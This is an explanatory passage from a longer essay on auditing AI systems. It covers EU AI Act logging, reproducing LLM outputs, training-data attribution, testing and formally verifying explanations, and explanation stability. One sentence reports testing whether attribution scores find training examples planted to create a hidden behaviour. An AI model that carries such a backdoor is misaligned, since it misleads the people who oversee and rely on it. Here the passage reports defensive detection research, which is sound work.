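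The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law from July 2026, postponed it because technical standards and national oversight bodies were running late. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring;
- 2 August 2028 for AI systems that are high-risk under the product laws in Annex I, such as those for medical devices.

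A system already on the market by then falls under the duty only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The log must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The article supports accountability for how people use a system but does not require an explanation of its output, so an investigator could read all these records without learning why the system matched two faces.

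### Why the same input can give different outputs

A log can show what a system produced. To check that the recorded model gives that output, or to study the model as it does so, an auditor has to run it again and get the same result. Reproducing the result is easy for the pneumonia formula but surprisingly hard for a language model.

Some of the variation is deliberate, because the software usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token. At higher temperatures, developers can repeat the same draws by saving the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only this source of randomness, and that numerical differences remain.

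The numerical differences come from rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because 1004 rounds down to 1000 each time. But 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010, because 1008 rounds up.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He, shows that the order varies mainly because servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up the sums differently depending on the batch's size. The number of other people using a service at that moment can therefore change how the computer rounds one user's calculation. The common explanation, that graphics chips (GPUs) run calculations in parallel and add up numbers in whatever order their cores finish, is incomplete,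 because a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives exactly the same answer each time.

A change in the last digit usually does not matter, but if two tokens have almost equal scores, it can change which one is chosen. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, so the rest of the text can then differ too. Thinking Machines Lab gave a model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

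To fix this, the laboratory replaced the standard numerical routines with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The new routines are slower, however. On a smaller model, a test workload that normally took 26 seconds took 42, about 62% longer, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that another team later reduced the overhead to about 34%. Other users' requests can also slow down. *LLM-42* (2026) describes one request that needed a reproducible answer, which forced its whole batch through the slower routines and cut the server's output by 56%.

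A more efficient method keeps the fast routines and fixes the batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processes each prompt on its own, then pads the batch with dummy entries while the model generates its answers, so that the batch size never changes. In tests, this produced identical outputs with 15% to 324% higher throughput than batch-invariant routines. In one example, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with batch-invariant routines and 32.6 with CoRun. Exact repetition is still slower than normal generation, but the delay now looks acceptable for decisions that someone may need to audit.

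It also requires much more than a saved prompt. The guarantee that Zhao and colleagues give holds only if all of the following stay the same:

- the prompt and the model's weights;
- the sampling settings and the seed;
- the hardware, and the way the server divides the model among several GPUs;
- the software, including the version of each numerical routine and the number format.

Two systems can each produce the same output every time they run the same input and still differ from each other, a problem that *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) addresses. An auditor with a different chip might therefore fail to reproduce a correctly logged output. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) measures the same dependence on batches in text-to-image models, and its authors knew of no evaluated fix as of November 2026.

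### From an output to the training data

Exact repetition shows that a model produces an output, but not which training examples led to it. Researchers usually define an example's influence as how much the output would have changed if the model had been trained without that example. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) calls this the gold standard, but computing it exactly would mean retraining the model once for every example.

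Influence functions estimate the change without retraining. They come from the statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to modern machine learning in 2017. Nautival (2026), in *Traceprop*, gives the formula as:

I(zᵢ, z_test) ≈ −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ)

Here zᵢ is a training example, z_test is the output under investigation, and L is the model's error, or loss. For a piece of generated text, the loss is low when the model considers the text likely. The other terms work as follows:

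- ∇L(zᵢ) is the gradient for the training example. It has one number for each parameter, which gives how quickly the error on that example changes as the parameter changes. Giving the example more weight in training pushes the parameters in the opposite direction, hence the minus sign.
- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the error over the whole training set curves around the fitted parameters. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the push into the distance that the parameters would actually move.
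- ∇L(z_test)ᵀ is the gradient for the output, written as a row so that it can multiply the rest. It converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the error on that output.

A negative result means that giving the example more weight would make the output more likely. To estimate the effect of removing the example, an analyst reverses the sign and divides by the number of training examples.

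For example, a hospital's model might have one parameter, the average of 100 past stays, and predict that every patient will stay 6 days. One of those 100 patients stayed 12 days. The error is half the squared difference between the predicted and actual stay. For a new patient who stays 5 days, the gradient is 6 − 5 = 1. For the 12-day patient, it is 6 − 12 = −6, and H is 1. The influence is −1 × 1 × (−6) = 6, so removing the 12-day patient should reduce the error for the new patient by about 6/100 = 0.06. Recalculating the average without the 12-day patient reduces the error from 0.500 to 0.441, a drop of 0.059.

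This takes a great deal of computation and memory in a large model. The Hessian has one row and one column for each parameter, so for eight billion parameters it has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, which makes it far too large to store or invert. The analyst also needs a gradient for every training example, and each gradient has eight billion numbers. Practical methods compress the gradients and approximate the Hessian, which makes the results somewhat less accurate. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, which is often untrue of neural networks.

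Berdoz and colleagues avoid working with the full Hessian by measuring how training on the output affects the model's error on each training example. They train two copies of the model for ten small steps, one to make the generated text more likely and the other to make it less likely. They then rank the training examples by how much the error on each differs between the two copies. The method assumes that the examples strongly affected by training on the output are also the ones that strongly affected the output.

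They compared their method with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by shared words. They trained the model for one more step on the examples each method chose and measured how much the probability of the output changed. For a small model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, BM25's top match changed the probability by 159%, compared with 134% for their method's top choice. For a model trained on literary texts, BM25's top 20 examples changed it by 104%, compared with 471% for theirs. Shared words therefore seem to work well for finding the source of a fact but poorly for finding the source of a style.

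This test may favour their method because the two work in a similar way. However, they also retrained the literary model without the examples each method ranked highest for four generated texts, and removing their method's choices raised the error more than removing the other methods' choices. This is direct evidence of influence, but only for four texts and a model small enough to retrain.

### Searching the training text with OLMoTrace

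For much larger models, developers can search for the output's wording in the training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a public tool that does this for the OLMo language models from the Allen Institute for AI. It searches everything used to train the model, which for the largest of them is 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool works in five steps:

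1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data. A stretch must consist of whole words, must not run past the end of a sentence or line, and must not sit inside a longer match.
2. It keeps the stretches that are long and contain unusual words. To rank them, it multiplies together how common each token is in the training data and prefers the lowest results. It keeps one stretch for every 20 tokens of the answer, so an answer of 458 tokens has 23.
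3. It retrieves up to ten passages from the training data for each stretch. If there are more than ten, it picks ten at random.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and merges passages that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25 by how relevant they are to the prompt and answer, and colours them by relevance.

The search is fast because the developers sort the training text in advance, with an entry for the text starting at each position, so a phrase can be looked up like a word in a dictionary. In a test on 98 conversations, whose answers averaged 458 tokens, the first three steps took 4.46 seconds per answer.

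The results help readers check claims. In one example, the model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool led to web pages with the same words, so a reader could assess those pages. But a match can also be irrelevant. Liu and colleagues had another language model grade the results, and it rated the top document relevant in 63% of conversations.

Liu and colleagues also warn that the documents "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect on the LM output". Nor should readers treat them as evidence for what the model wrote. As with Steerling-8B's retrieval of similar training data, a match shows only that the texts are similar. If a sentence appears in 5,000 documents, the tool shows ten of them, and the model would probably have written the same sentence without those ten in its training data. The tool will also miss a document that states a fact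 in different words, even if the model learned the fact from it. Liu and colleagues chose word matching because they consider influence functions intractable for trillions of tokens. They expect matching documents to be influential more often than others, and the Wikipedia results from Berdoz and colleagues support this for facts.

The tool also needs the complete training data. The Allen Institute publishes its data, but most leading developers do not, so outsiders cannot run such a search on their models.

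### Building attribution into training

Most influence methods run after training and must go through all the data again to calculate gradients that training already computed and discarded. Traceprop, the software that Nautival describes, saves a compressed version of each example's gradient during training, along with the statistics needed to approximate the Hessian. On a model with one billion parameters, this made training 2.6% slower, compared with 10.7% for the best setting of an existing tool. With 6.9 billion parameters, the figures were 11.3% and 27.0%. These were short fine-tuning runs that adjusted only a small set of added weights, so they do not show how much logging would slow the original training of a large model.

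It is harder to check whether the attributions are right. The standard test is to retrain a model hundreds of times on random parts of the data and see how well the scores predict the results. Nautival could do this only for a very small model. Its scores had a correlation of 0.641 with the results, practically the same as the existing tool's 0.639, while random scores had a correlation near zero. On a model with 160 million parameters, random variation between training runs was too large to show whether any method was better than the others. The scores were also no better than simpler techniques at finding examples that Nautival had deliberately mislabelled or planted to create a hidden behaviour. Logging attribution scores now takes little compute, even for models that are too large for anyone to check the scores by retraining.

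Another option is to train the model to name its sources. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DebugLM*, gave each of five data sets its own tag and trained two models with eight billion parameters on two versions of every example. One version was normal. The other began with a special debugging marker and ended with the tag of the data set it came from. The training objective added the two errors together:

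L = L_std + β L_debug

Here L_std is the error on normal examples, L_debug is the error on tagged examples, and β sets the weight given to the tagged examples. After training, a developer can put the marker before a prompt to make the model add a source tag to its answer.

On new examples, the two models named the correct data set about 96% of the time. But a separate classifier with one billion parameters, trained to sort answers by data set, was correct 98% to 99% of the time without access to the inside of the models. A correct tag may therefore mean only that the model recognises what kind of text belongs to which data set. The tags held up better than the outside methods when Mo and colleagues converted questions to multiple choice, which left a single letter as the answer, so the models had learned more than a writing style.

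Even so, the tags do not establish where an answer came from. Both models had trained on huge amounts of untagged text before this experiment. If a model learned a medical fact from that earlier text, it could still label the answer with the medical data set's tag, and the test would count this as correct. To find out whether a data set was responsible for an answer, researchers would have to train the model without it and compare the answers.

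### What a complete record leaves out

Suppose the hospital replaced its pneumonia formula with a neural network and kept the original patient data, every cleaning step, the code, the seed, the software versions and a log of each prediction. It could then reproduce any risk score exactly. But if a doctor asked why the network gave an asthmatic patient a lower score than a similar patient without asthma, repeating the calculation would not explain the difference. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* argues that stored records make a model interpretable because people can trace its behaviour from training to use. The paper's regression example supports this claim, since the model it traced was a line that anyone could read. Its income classifier is evidence against the claim, because the researchers could not simulate the classifier's behaviour from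 equally careful records.

Sometimes the records contain the reason for an output. If a clerk had swapped two columns in the patient table, the cleaning script might show it, and nobody would need to understand the network. Records also let an investigator look for the reason by restoring the exact model, changing an input and seeing what happens. Without records, a hospital could not be sure it was testing the right version.

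With the original formula, the doctor could trace the output further back. The record would link the weight of −0.5 to a training run and a table of patients, and influence scores could identify the patients whose data had lowered the weight. Many of them would probably be people with asthma who had survived pneumonia. The table would not show whether asthma had protected them or whether doctors had treated them differently.

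## Verifiability: testing and proving what an explanation says

With complete records, a hospital can rerun its model and get the same risk score, but it still has to check whether the explanation that comes with the score is true. It can do this only if the explanation contains a claim that could turn out to be false.

### Claims that could turn out false

Suppose a 60-year-old with low blood pressure and asthma wants to know why the hospital did not flag them. The explanation "Asthma mattered" is almost impossible to disprove, because it gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. "Without asthma, you would have been above the threshold" is a counterfactual explanation, and anyone with the model can check it by removing asthma from the record and running the model again. The risk rises from 9.1% to 14.2%, so the claim is true. But it would be false to tell the 70-year-old with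 low blood pressure and asthma that removing asthma would reverse the decision, because the hospital flags that patient either way.

Explanations of images have the same problem. A coloured patch on a chest X-ray with the caption "this region mattered" rules out very little. A more testable caption would state a specific result, such as "darkening this region by 20% changes the prediction from pneumonia to healthy".

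Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, call a claim falsifiable if targeted tests or interventions could in principle prove it wrong. They repeat Leavitt and Morcos's complaint that heat maps often help people build intuitions without giving them a hypothesis to test. Falsifiability is a stricter standard than the record-keeping in *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, although testing each of that paper's counterfactuals would have taken only one run of the model.

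The test must also be able to catch a false explanation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, criticise an Anthropic tool whose training score cannot do this. The tool uses two copies of a language model. One turns an activation, the numbers inside the network at one point in a text, into a short English description. The other tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and the score depends on how close it gets.

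A description might say that an activation appears around words like "sorry" and that its purpose is to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to rebuild the activation, so the second could be false without lowering the score. Anthropic's measurements partly support this criticism. Removing true statements about the input text lowered the score more than removing false ones, but the trend was noisy, and the rate of invented details did not fall during training. Anthropic's researchers also recommend confirming the tool's descriptions by other methods.

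Šekrst and Geld prefer interventions, citing an earlier experiment at Anthropic. When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it answered "Austin". The researchers suspected that the model first represented Texas internally. When they replaced the feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence because a wrong explanation would probably have predicted the wrong answer. However, the researchers found the features with a substitute model trained to imitate Claude, and analyzing a single prompt took a lot of human work.

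### Replacing the trained weights with random ones

Researchers also test whole explanation methods, which is quicker than checking claims one by one. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps, which are heat maps that score each pixel of an image by its importance to a prediction. They made a map for a trained network, replaced the network's weights with random numbers, and made the map again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same cannot depend on what the trained network learned.

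They replaced the weights either in one layer at a time or cumulatively, starting at the output. The results differed sharply between methods that many people had considered similar:

| Method | How it scores a pixel | Result in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How quickly the prediction's score changes as the pixel changes | Passed |
| GradCAM | Gradients at a late layer of the network, which give a coarse map | Passed |
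| Guided Backprop | The gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by Guided Backprop | Failed |
| Gradient × input | The gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Mixed |
| Integrated Gradients | The average gradient between a blank image and the real one, multiplied by the difference between them | Mixed |

Guided Backprop's map of a bird barely changed even when every weight was random. It also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects and needs no training. The two mixed methods were harder to judge because the bird's outline remained visible in their maps, but the pattern of pixels counting for and against the prediction changed almost completely once the top layers were random.

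In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the answers. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and a viewer could easily have mistaken the map for a sensible explanation. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later tested eight methods and found that all those that leave gradients unmodified respond to random weights.

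The verdict on Guided Backprop is more doubtful. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) points out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may do the same, so similar maps do not necessarily mean the method is faulty. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the correct map was known and should differ from a random network's map. In one, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one of two groups. Guided Backprop passed this test because it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for the random one.

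A method can also pass the test without giving any information. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves that maps of pure noise score extremely well, because two independent noise patterns don't resemble each other. The paper also explains why an accurate map should stay partly the same during the test. When only the top layers are random, the lower layers still ignore the same parts of the image, such as the smooth surface of a lake, so those parts cannot affect the output before or after the change. In a network with connections that skip layers, even the outputs stayed similar after the researchers randomised a layer.

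Binder and colleagues then compared the results with those from a test that covers parts of the image and measures how much the prediction changes. Guided Backprop did clearly better than the plain gradient in that test, although it had done worse in the randomisation test. They also cite work showing that Integrated Gradients passes if researchers keep the plus and minus signs in its maps.

The randomisation test is therefore best for ruling methods out. If a method's map stays the same when every weight is randomised, on a task where it should change, the method can't be used to find out what the network has learned. Passing the test is only weak evidence for a method, and the amount of change does not show which of two methods is better.

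### Random baselines for language models

Researchers have since applied this idea to sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for studying language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few patterns from a dictionary of tens of thousands. Researchers hope that each pattern corresponds to a concept. A language model usually writes a label for each pattern, and the label scores highly if it predicts where in a text the pattern is active.

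In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. The labels for the autoencoders' features often scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones, especially at the larger sizes. When the researchers fed a trained model noise in place of words, the scores fell to about chance, so the metric did not give high scores to everything.

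The labels for the random models may be true. Their patterns tended to respond to one word or a few, and "active on the word *the*" can be an accurate label. In the later layers of the trained models, the patterns responded to a wider range of words, which is consistent with those layers containing more abstract concepts. A high score therefore supports the label as a description of when the pattern is active, but it doesn't establish that the model learned the pattern in training.

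Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomised the autoencoder. They froze some of its parts at random values, or kept them close to their random starting values. These restricted versions scored nearly as well as fully trained ones:

- 0.87 against 0.90 for how well labels predicted activity;
- 0.69 against 0.72 for how well single patterns identified known concepts;
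- 0.73 against 0.72 for using the patterns to edit the model's behaviour.

They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known patterns, some common and some rare. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tested found only 7% to 9% of the true patterns, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth found 43%. In a real language model the true patterns are unknown, so a researcher could not tell from the reconstruction score alone how much the autoencoder had missed.

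### Four families of methods against three standards

In a May 2026 paper, Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods on whether their claims meet scientific standards. Besides falsifiability, they ask for reproducibility, which means that the method finds the same mechanism across runs and small changes, and predictability, which means that its claims correctly predict the model's behaviour in new situations.

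| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottlenecks | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Attention here means treating a language model's attention weights as an explanation. These weights control how much each token draws on the others. Probing means training a small classifier to detect a property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from a model's activations. None of the four methods met all three standards.

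Concept bottlenecks did best on falsifiability because a person can change a concept and see whether the prediction changes as expected. Lee and colleagues cite a study of knee X-rays in which predictions improved after experts corrected the concepts. But the experts' concepts do not transfer easily to other tasks.

The low rating for sparse autoencoders rests on more evidence. The patterns they find depend on the training data, and one that seemed to control a model's refusals in chats did not carry over to ordinary web text. Intervening on a pattern can also work for some inputs and fail for others. The claims are still testable, because a failed intervention counts as evidence against them.

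The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, and they give no scoring procedure. Another group could reasonably rate several entries one step higher or lower, but it would be hard to argue that any of the four methods now deserves three clear passes.

### Proving that a reason is sufficient

Tests cover only the cases someone tries, but some explanations are precise enough to prove, and a proof can cover every case within stated limits.

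A sufficient reason for a prediction is a set of features whose values guarantee that prediction, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if removing any feature from the set would destroy the guarantee. In symbols, for a model f and a patient x, a set of features S is sufficient if

f(z) = f(x) for every permitted patient z who has the same values as x for the features in S

Take the 70-year-old with low blood pressure and asthma, and suppose that the pneumonia model accepts ages from 50 to 90. The hospital flags patients whose log-odds are above −2.197. Since the formula only adds up separate contributions, the worst case is easy to find by setting each free feature to whatever lowers the total most. Leaving one feature free at a time gives:

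- Age 70 and low blood pressure fixed: the worst case is a patient with asthma, at −3 + 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.5 = −1.9. The hospital still flags them.
- Age 70 and asthma fixed: the worst case has normal blood pressure, at −3 + 0.8 − 0.5 = −2.7. The hospital does not flag them.
- Low blood pressure and asthma fixed: the worst case is aged 50, at −3 + 0.8 − 0.5 = −2.7. The hospital does not flag them.

Freeing more features can never raise the worst case, so a feature from a pair that has already failed must also fail alone. This rules out age, low blood pressure and asthma as single features. Age 70 and low blood pressure together guarantee the flag, and no smaller set does.

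This explanation is proved, but it leaves out the model's strangest feature, which is that it treats asthma as protective. A doctor who read "flagged because of age 70 and low blood pressure" would not learn that asthma lowered this patient's predicted risk from 19.8% to 13.0%. The definition excludes asthma because its effect was too small to change the decision.

Another patient's explanation would reveal it. For a 60-year-old with low blood pressure and no asthma, the hospital needs all three facts to guarantee the flag. The log-odds can fall to −2.3 if asthma is allowed to vary, to −2.6 if blood pressure is, and to −2.2, just below the threshold, if age is. The minimal sufficient reason is therefore "aged 60, low blood pressure, no asthma", and a doctor might well ask why not having a lung disease counts towards a warning.

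The result also depends on the permitted range of inputs. If the hospital used the model only for patients aged 65 to 90, low blood pressure alone would guarantee the flag, since even a 65-year-old with asthma would have log-odds of −2.1. The 70-year-old and the formula would be unchanged. A proved explanation should therefore come with the range of inputs it covers.

### How software proves a claim about a network

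The worst case for a neural network is much harder to find, because raising an input can increase the output in one place and reduce it in another. Verification software instead calculates limits that the output cannot cross, a technique called bound propagation. Many networks consist mostly of weighted sums followed by ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Consider one unit that computes ReLU(2a − b), where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b lies between 0.1 and 0.3:

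1. Doubling a gives a value between 0.8 and 1.2.
2. The smallest value of 2a − b is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the largest is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1.
3. Both limits are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the output lies in [0.5, 1.1].

This short calculation covers infinitely many combinations of a and b. The software repeats it through the network until it has limits for the final output. If the lower limit for a risk score is above the hospital's threshold, the software has proved that the hospital will flag every patient in the range.

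The limits usually get looser in deeper networks. For example, if two units both output the same value *a*, their difference is always zero. But software that stores only the range of each unit, 0.4 to 0.6, will calculate that the difference could be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.2. Better methods store the limits as linear formulas in the original inputs, so the two copies of *a* cancel out.

If the limits are still too loose, the software splits the problem into smaller cases and proves each one separately. It can split the range of an input, or split on a ReLU, with one case where it outputs zero and another where it passes its input through. Combining splitting with computing limits is called branch and bound. It can eventually settle many questions that a single pass cannot, but splitting on 30 units can create more than a billion cases.

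The same software could find a minimal sufficient reason for a network's prediction. It would start with every input fixed, free them one at a time, and fix an input again if freeing it could change the prediction. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so the search would take about 85 hours if each check took 100 seconds. If some checks ran out of time, the software could keep those inputs fixed, and the result would still be a sufficient reason, though perhaps not a minimal one.

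### What size of network current verifiers handle

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest comparison of these programs, from July 2026, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each problem consists of a network, a claim about it and a time limit. A program earns points by proving the claim or finding a counterexample, and loses 15 times as many for a wrong answer as it earns for a right one.

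The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bound propagation with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The networks had between 100 and 138 million parameters, but the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
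| Generated pictures of a vehicle ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 95.2% |
| Classification of small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 80.0% |

When researchers first tried the problems on collision-avoidance networks, some took days and others never finished. Three programs now settle all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per problem. The percentages for different kinds of network are not strictly comparable, because the organisers of some problem sets removed easy cases. For example, α,β-CROWN settled 63.3% of a set of 60 problems, most of which were chosen because it had previously needed more than 100 seconds or run out of time on them.

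Most of the image problems concern very small changes. One group tests whether changing each colour value by up to 2/255 of its full range could make the network misclassify a photograph. A network trained to make such proofs easier classified 83.5% of test photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved for 66.0% of them that no change of this size could cause a mistake. Proving a sufficient reason for an image would usually be harder, because the free pixels could take any value from black to white.

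Large language models are still far too large for this kind of proof. The competition's vision transformers, which share the basic design of most language models, had only two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, while Steerling-8B has about 100,000 times as many. The competition did include sentence classification, but any proof covered only a network with about 4,000 parameters, not the separate language model that converted each sentence into the network's 30 input numbers.

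A proof also depends on the program that produces it. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the program in fourth place and one for the winner. The program in second place, which its developers wrote in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, had none. To catch mistakes, the organisers include some problems with known answers and run the network on every reported counterexample.

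Rounding is a further difficulty because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while the network runs on rounded numbers. A case very close to the boundary can therefore give a different result in practice. In the longer term, the organisers want each program to produce its proofs in a form that others can check.

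## Stability: does the explanation survive small changes?

A doctor may check an explanation for one patient, find it correct, and then get a very different one for an almost identical patient. The same patient's explanation may also change after the developers retrain the model, even if the risk score stays the same. The meaning of this instability depends on whether the patient or the model changed.

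| What changes | Example | What instability would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The input | A patient's age goes from 70 to 71 | The model behaves differently for the two inputs, or the explanation method is too sensitive |
| The explanation method's random sampling | An analyst runs LIME twice on the same patient | The explanation contains noise |
| The training data | The hospital refits the model on a different sample of patients | The data do not settle the point |
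| The training run | The developers retrain with a new seed | Several solutions fit about equally well, and the explanation describes one of them |

### Measuring sensitivity to the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a measure that divides the change in an explanation by the change in the input. If e(x) is the explanation for input x, written as a list of numbers, then

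L(x) = the largest value of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ for any input x′ close to x

The double bars mean the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Mathematicians call L a local Lipschitz constant.

Suppose a method gives two features the attributions (0.6, 0.1), and after the input moves by 0.1 it gives them (0.1, 0.6). The attributions change by −0.5 and +0.5, so the length of the change is √(0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 0.707. Dividing by the distance the input moved, 0.1, gives about 7.1. Another nearby input might give a higher ratio, so L is at least 7.1. Finding the worst nearby input requires a search. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 attempts per case, or 40 for slow methods, so their estimates may be too low.

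No value of L is good or bad in itself, and they used L only to compare methods. L also depends on the units of the inputs. In the pneumonia formula, the age contribution changes by 0.04 for each year, so L for a change in age is 0.04 if the hospital records age in years and 0.4 if it uses decades. If the explanation is the list of weights (0.04, 0.8, −0.5), L is zero, because every patient gets the same list.

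### Fragile explanations of images

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for imperceptible changes to photographs that would alter the explanation as much as possible while leaving the network's label the same. They tested three methods of scoring pixels, including the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, on 512 photographs that the network had classified correctly. In one photograph of a trailer truck, the change moved the highlighted area from the truck to a cloud above it.

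Randomly shifting every pixel value up or down by 8, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, also changed which pixels scored highest. On average, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. But the overall shape of the maps did not change substantially. The percentage overstates the visible change because a highlight that moves by one pixel counts as a miss.

Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected an output. On a network that told roses from sunflowers, a targeted change pushed an average of three of the five most influential training images out of the top five. In one case, the images offered as the explanation for a sunflower changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses, even though the network's confidence in the label "sunflower" had increased.

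A year later, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola made a barely visible change to a photograph of a bull mastiff. The network's confidence moved only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the heat map was very different. They also tested LIME and SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs using a formula from game theory. Both were stable on a linear classifier but unstable on a neural network. Methods like these, which query the model on altered inputs, were generally less stable than gradient-based methods.

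Most of these experiments searched for the worst case on networks that are now old and small. They are good evidence that an explanation can change even when the prediction does not, but they do not show how often this happens by accident in current systems.

### When the explanation should change

Some of this instability comes from the model rather than the explanation method. Suppose a model scores patients by the worse of two symptoms, f = max(a, b). A patient with a = 0.52 and b = 0.48 gets a score of 0.52, and a small change in b would make no difference, so the gradient is (1, 0). A patient with a = 0.48 and b = 0.52 gets the same score, but now only b matters and the gradient is (0, 1). The input has moved by 0.057 and the explanation by 1.41, a ratio of 25. Both explanations are correct despite this high ratio.

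Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the differences between their gradient maps to differences in the network's sensitivity. Each map correctly measured how sensitive the network was at one exact input, both before and after the change. If the input changes by a small amount δ, the gradient changes by approximately Hδ, where H is the Hessian of the network's score with respect to the input. A linear model's gradient never changes because the model has no curvature, but a deep network's score can curve sharply in many places, and tiny changes to an image's many pixels can add up to a large change in the gradient.

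An explanation of a decision also has to change when the decision does. For example, the imaginary hospital does not flag a 70-year-old with normal blood pressure and no asthma, whose risk is 9.98%, but it flags a similar 71-year-old, whose risk is 10.3%.

How much stability to ask for depends on the purpose, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola point out. An engineer debugging a network needs to know about every pixel that affected the output, including irrelevant background noise. A scientist studying the disease needs the patterns that the network uses consistently, and may reasonably want the explanation to be more stable than the network. An analyst cannot tell from the L score alone whether the explanation method or the model is erratic, but can find out by testing each explanation at its own input, for example by raising *a* slightly and checking whether the model's score rises as the explanation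 predicts.

### Noise from the explanation method

LIME fits its simple formula by running the model on randomly altered copies of a case. Any difference between two runs on the same patient and model therefore comes from the random copies. Suppose LIME's attribution for asthma in some neural network typically varies by 0.2 between runs that use 100 copies each. The scatter shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so reducing it to 0.02 would take 10,000 copies. Saving the random seed would make the explanation repeatable but no more accurate. The pneumonia formula avoids the problem because a linear fit to its log-odds recovers the same weights from almost any set of copies.

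Benchmarks for explanation tools are noisy too. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran standard benchmarks five times each on one unchanged sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's activations into patterns. Depending on the benchmark, scores typically varied between runs by 0.2% to 23% of their average. On the noisiest benchmark in the main comparison, the average score was 0.094, and a difference of less than 0.083 between two single runs could be noise. With one run each on this benchmark, two similar autoencoders would differ in score mostly because of noise.

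### A different sample of patients

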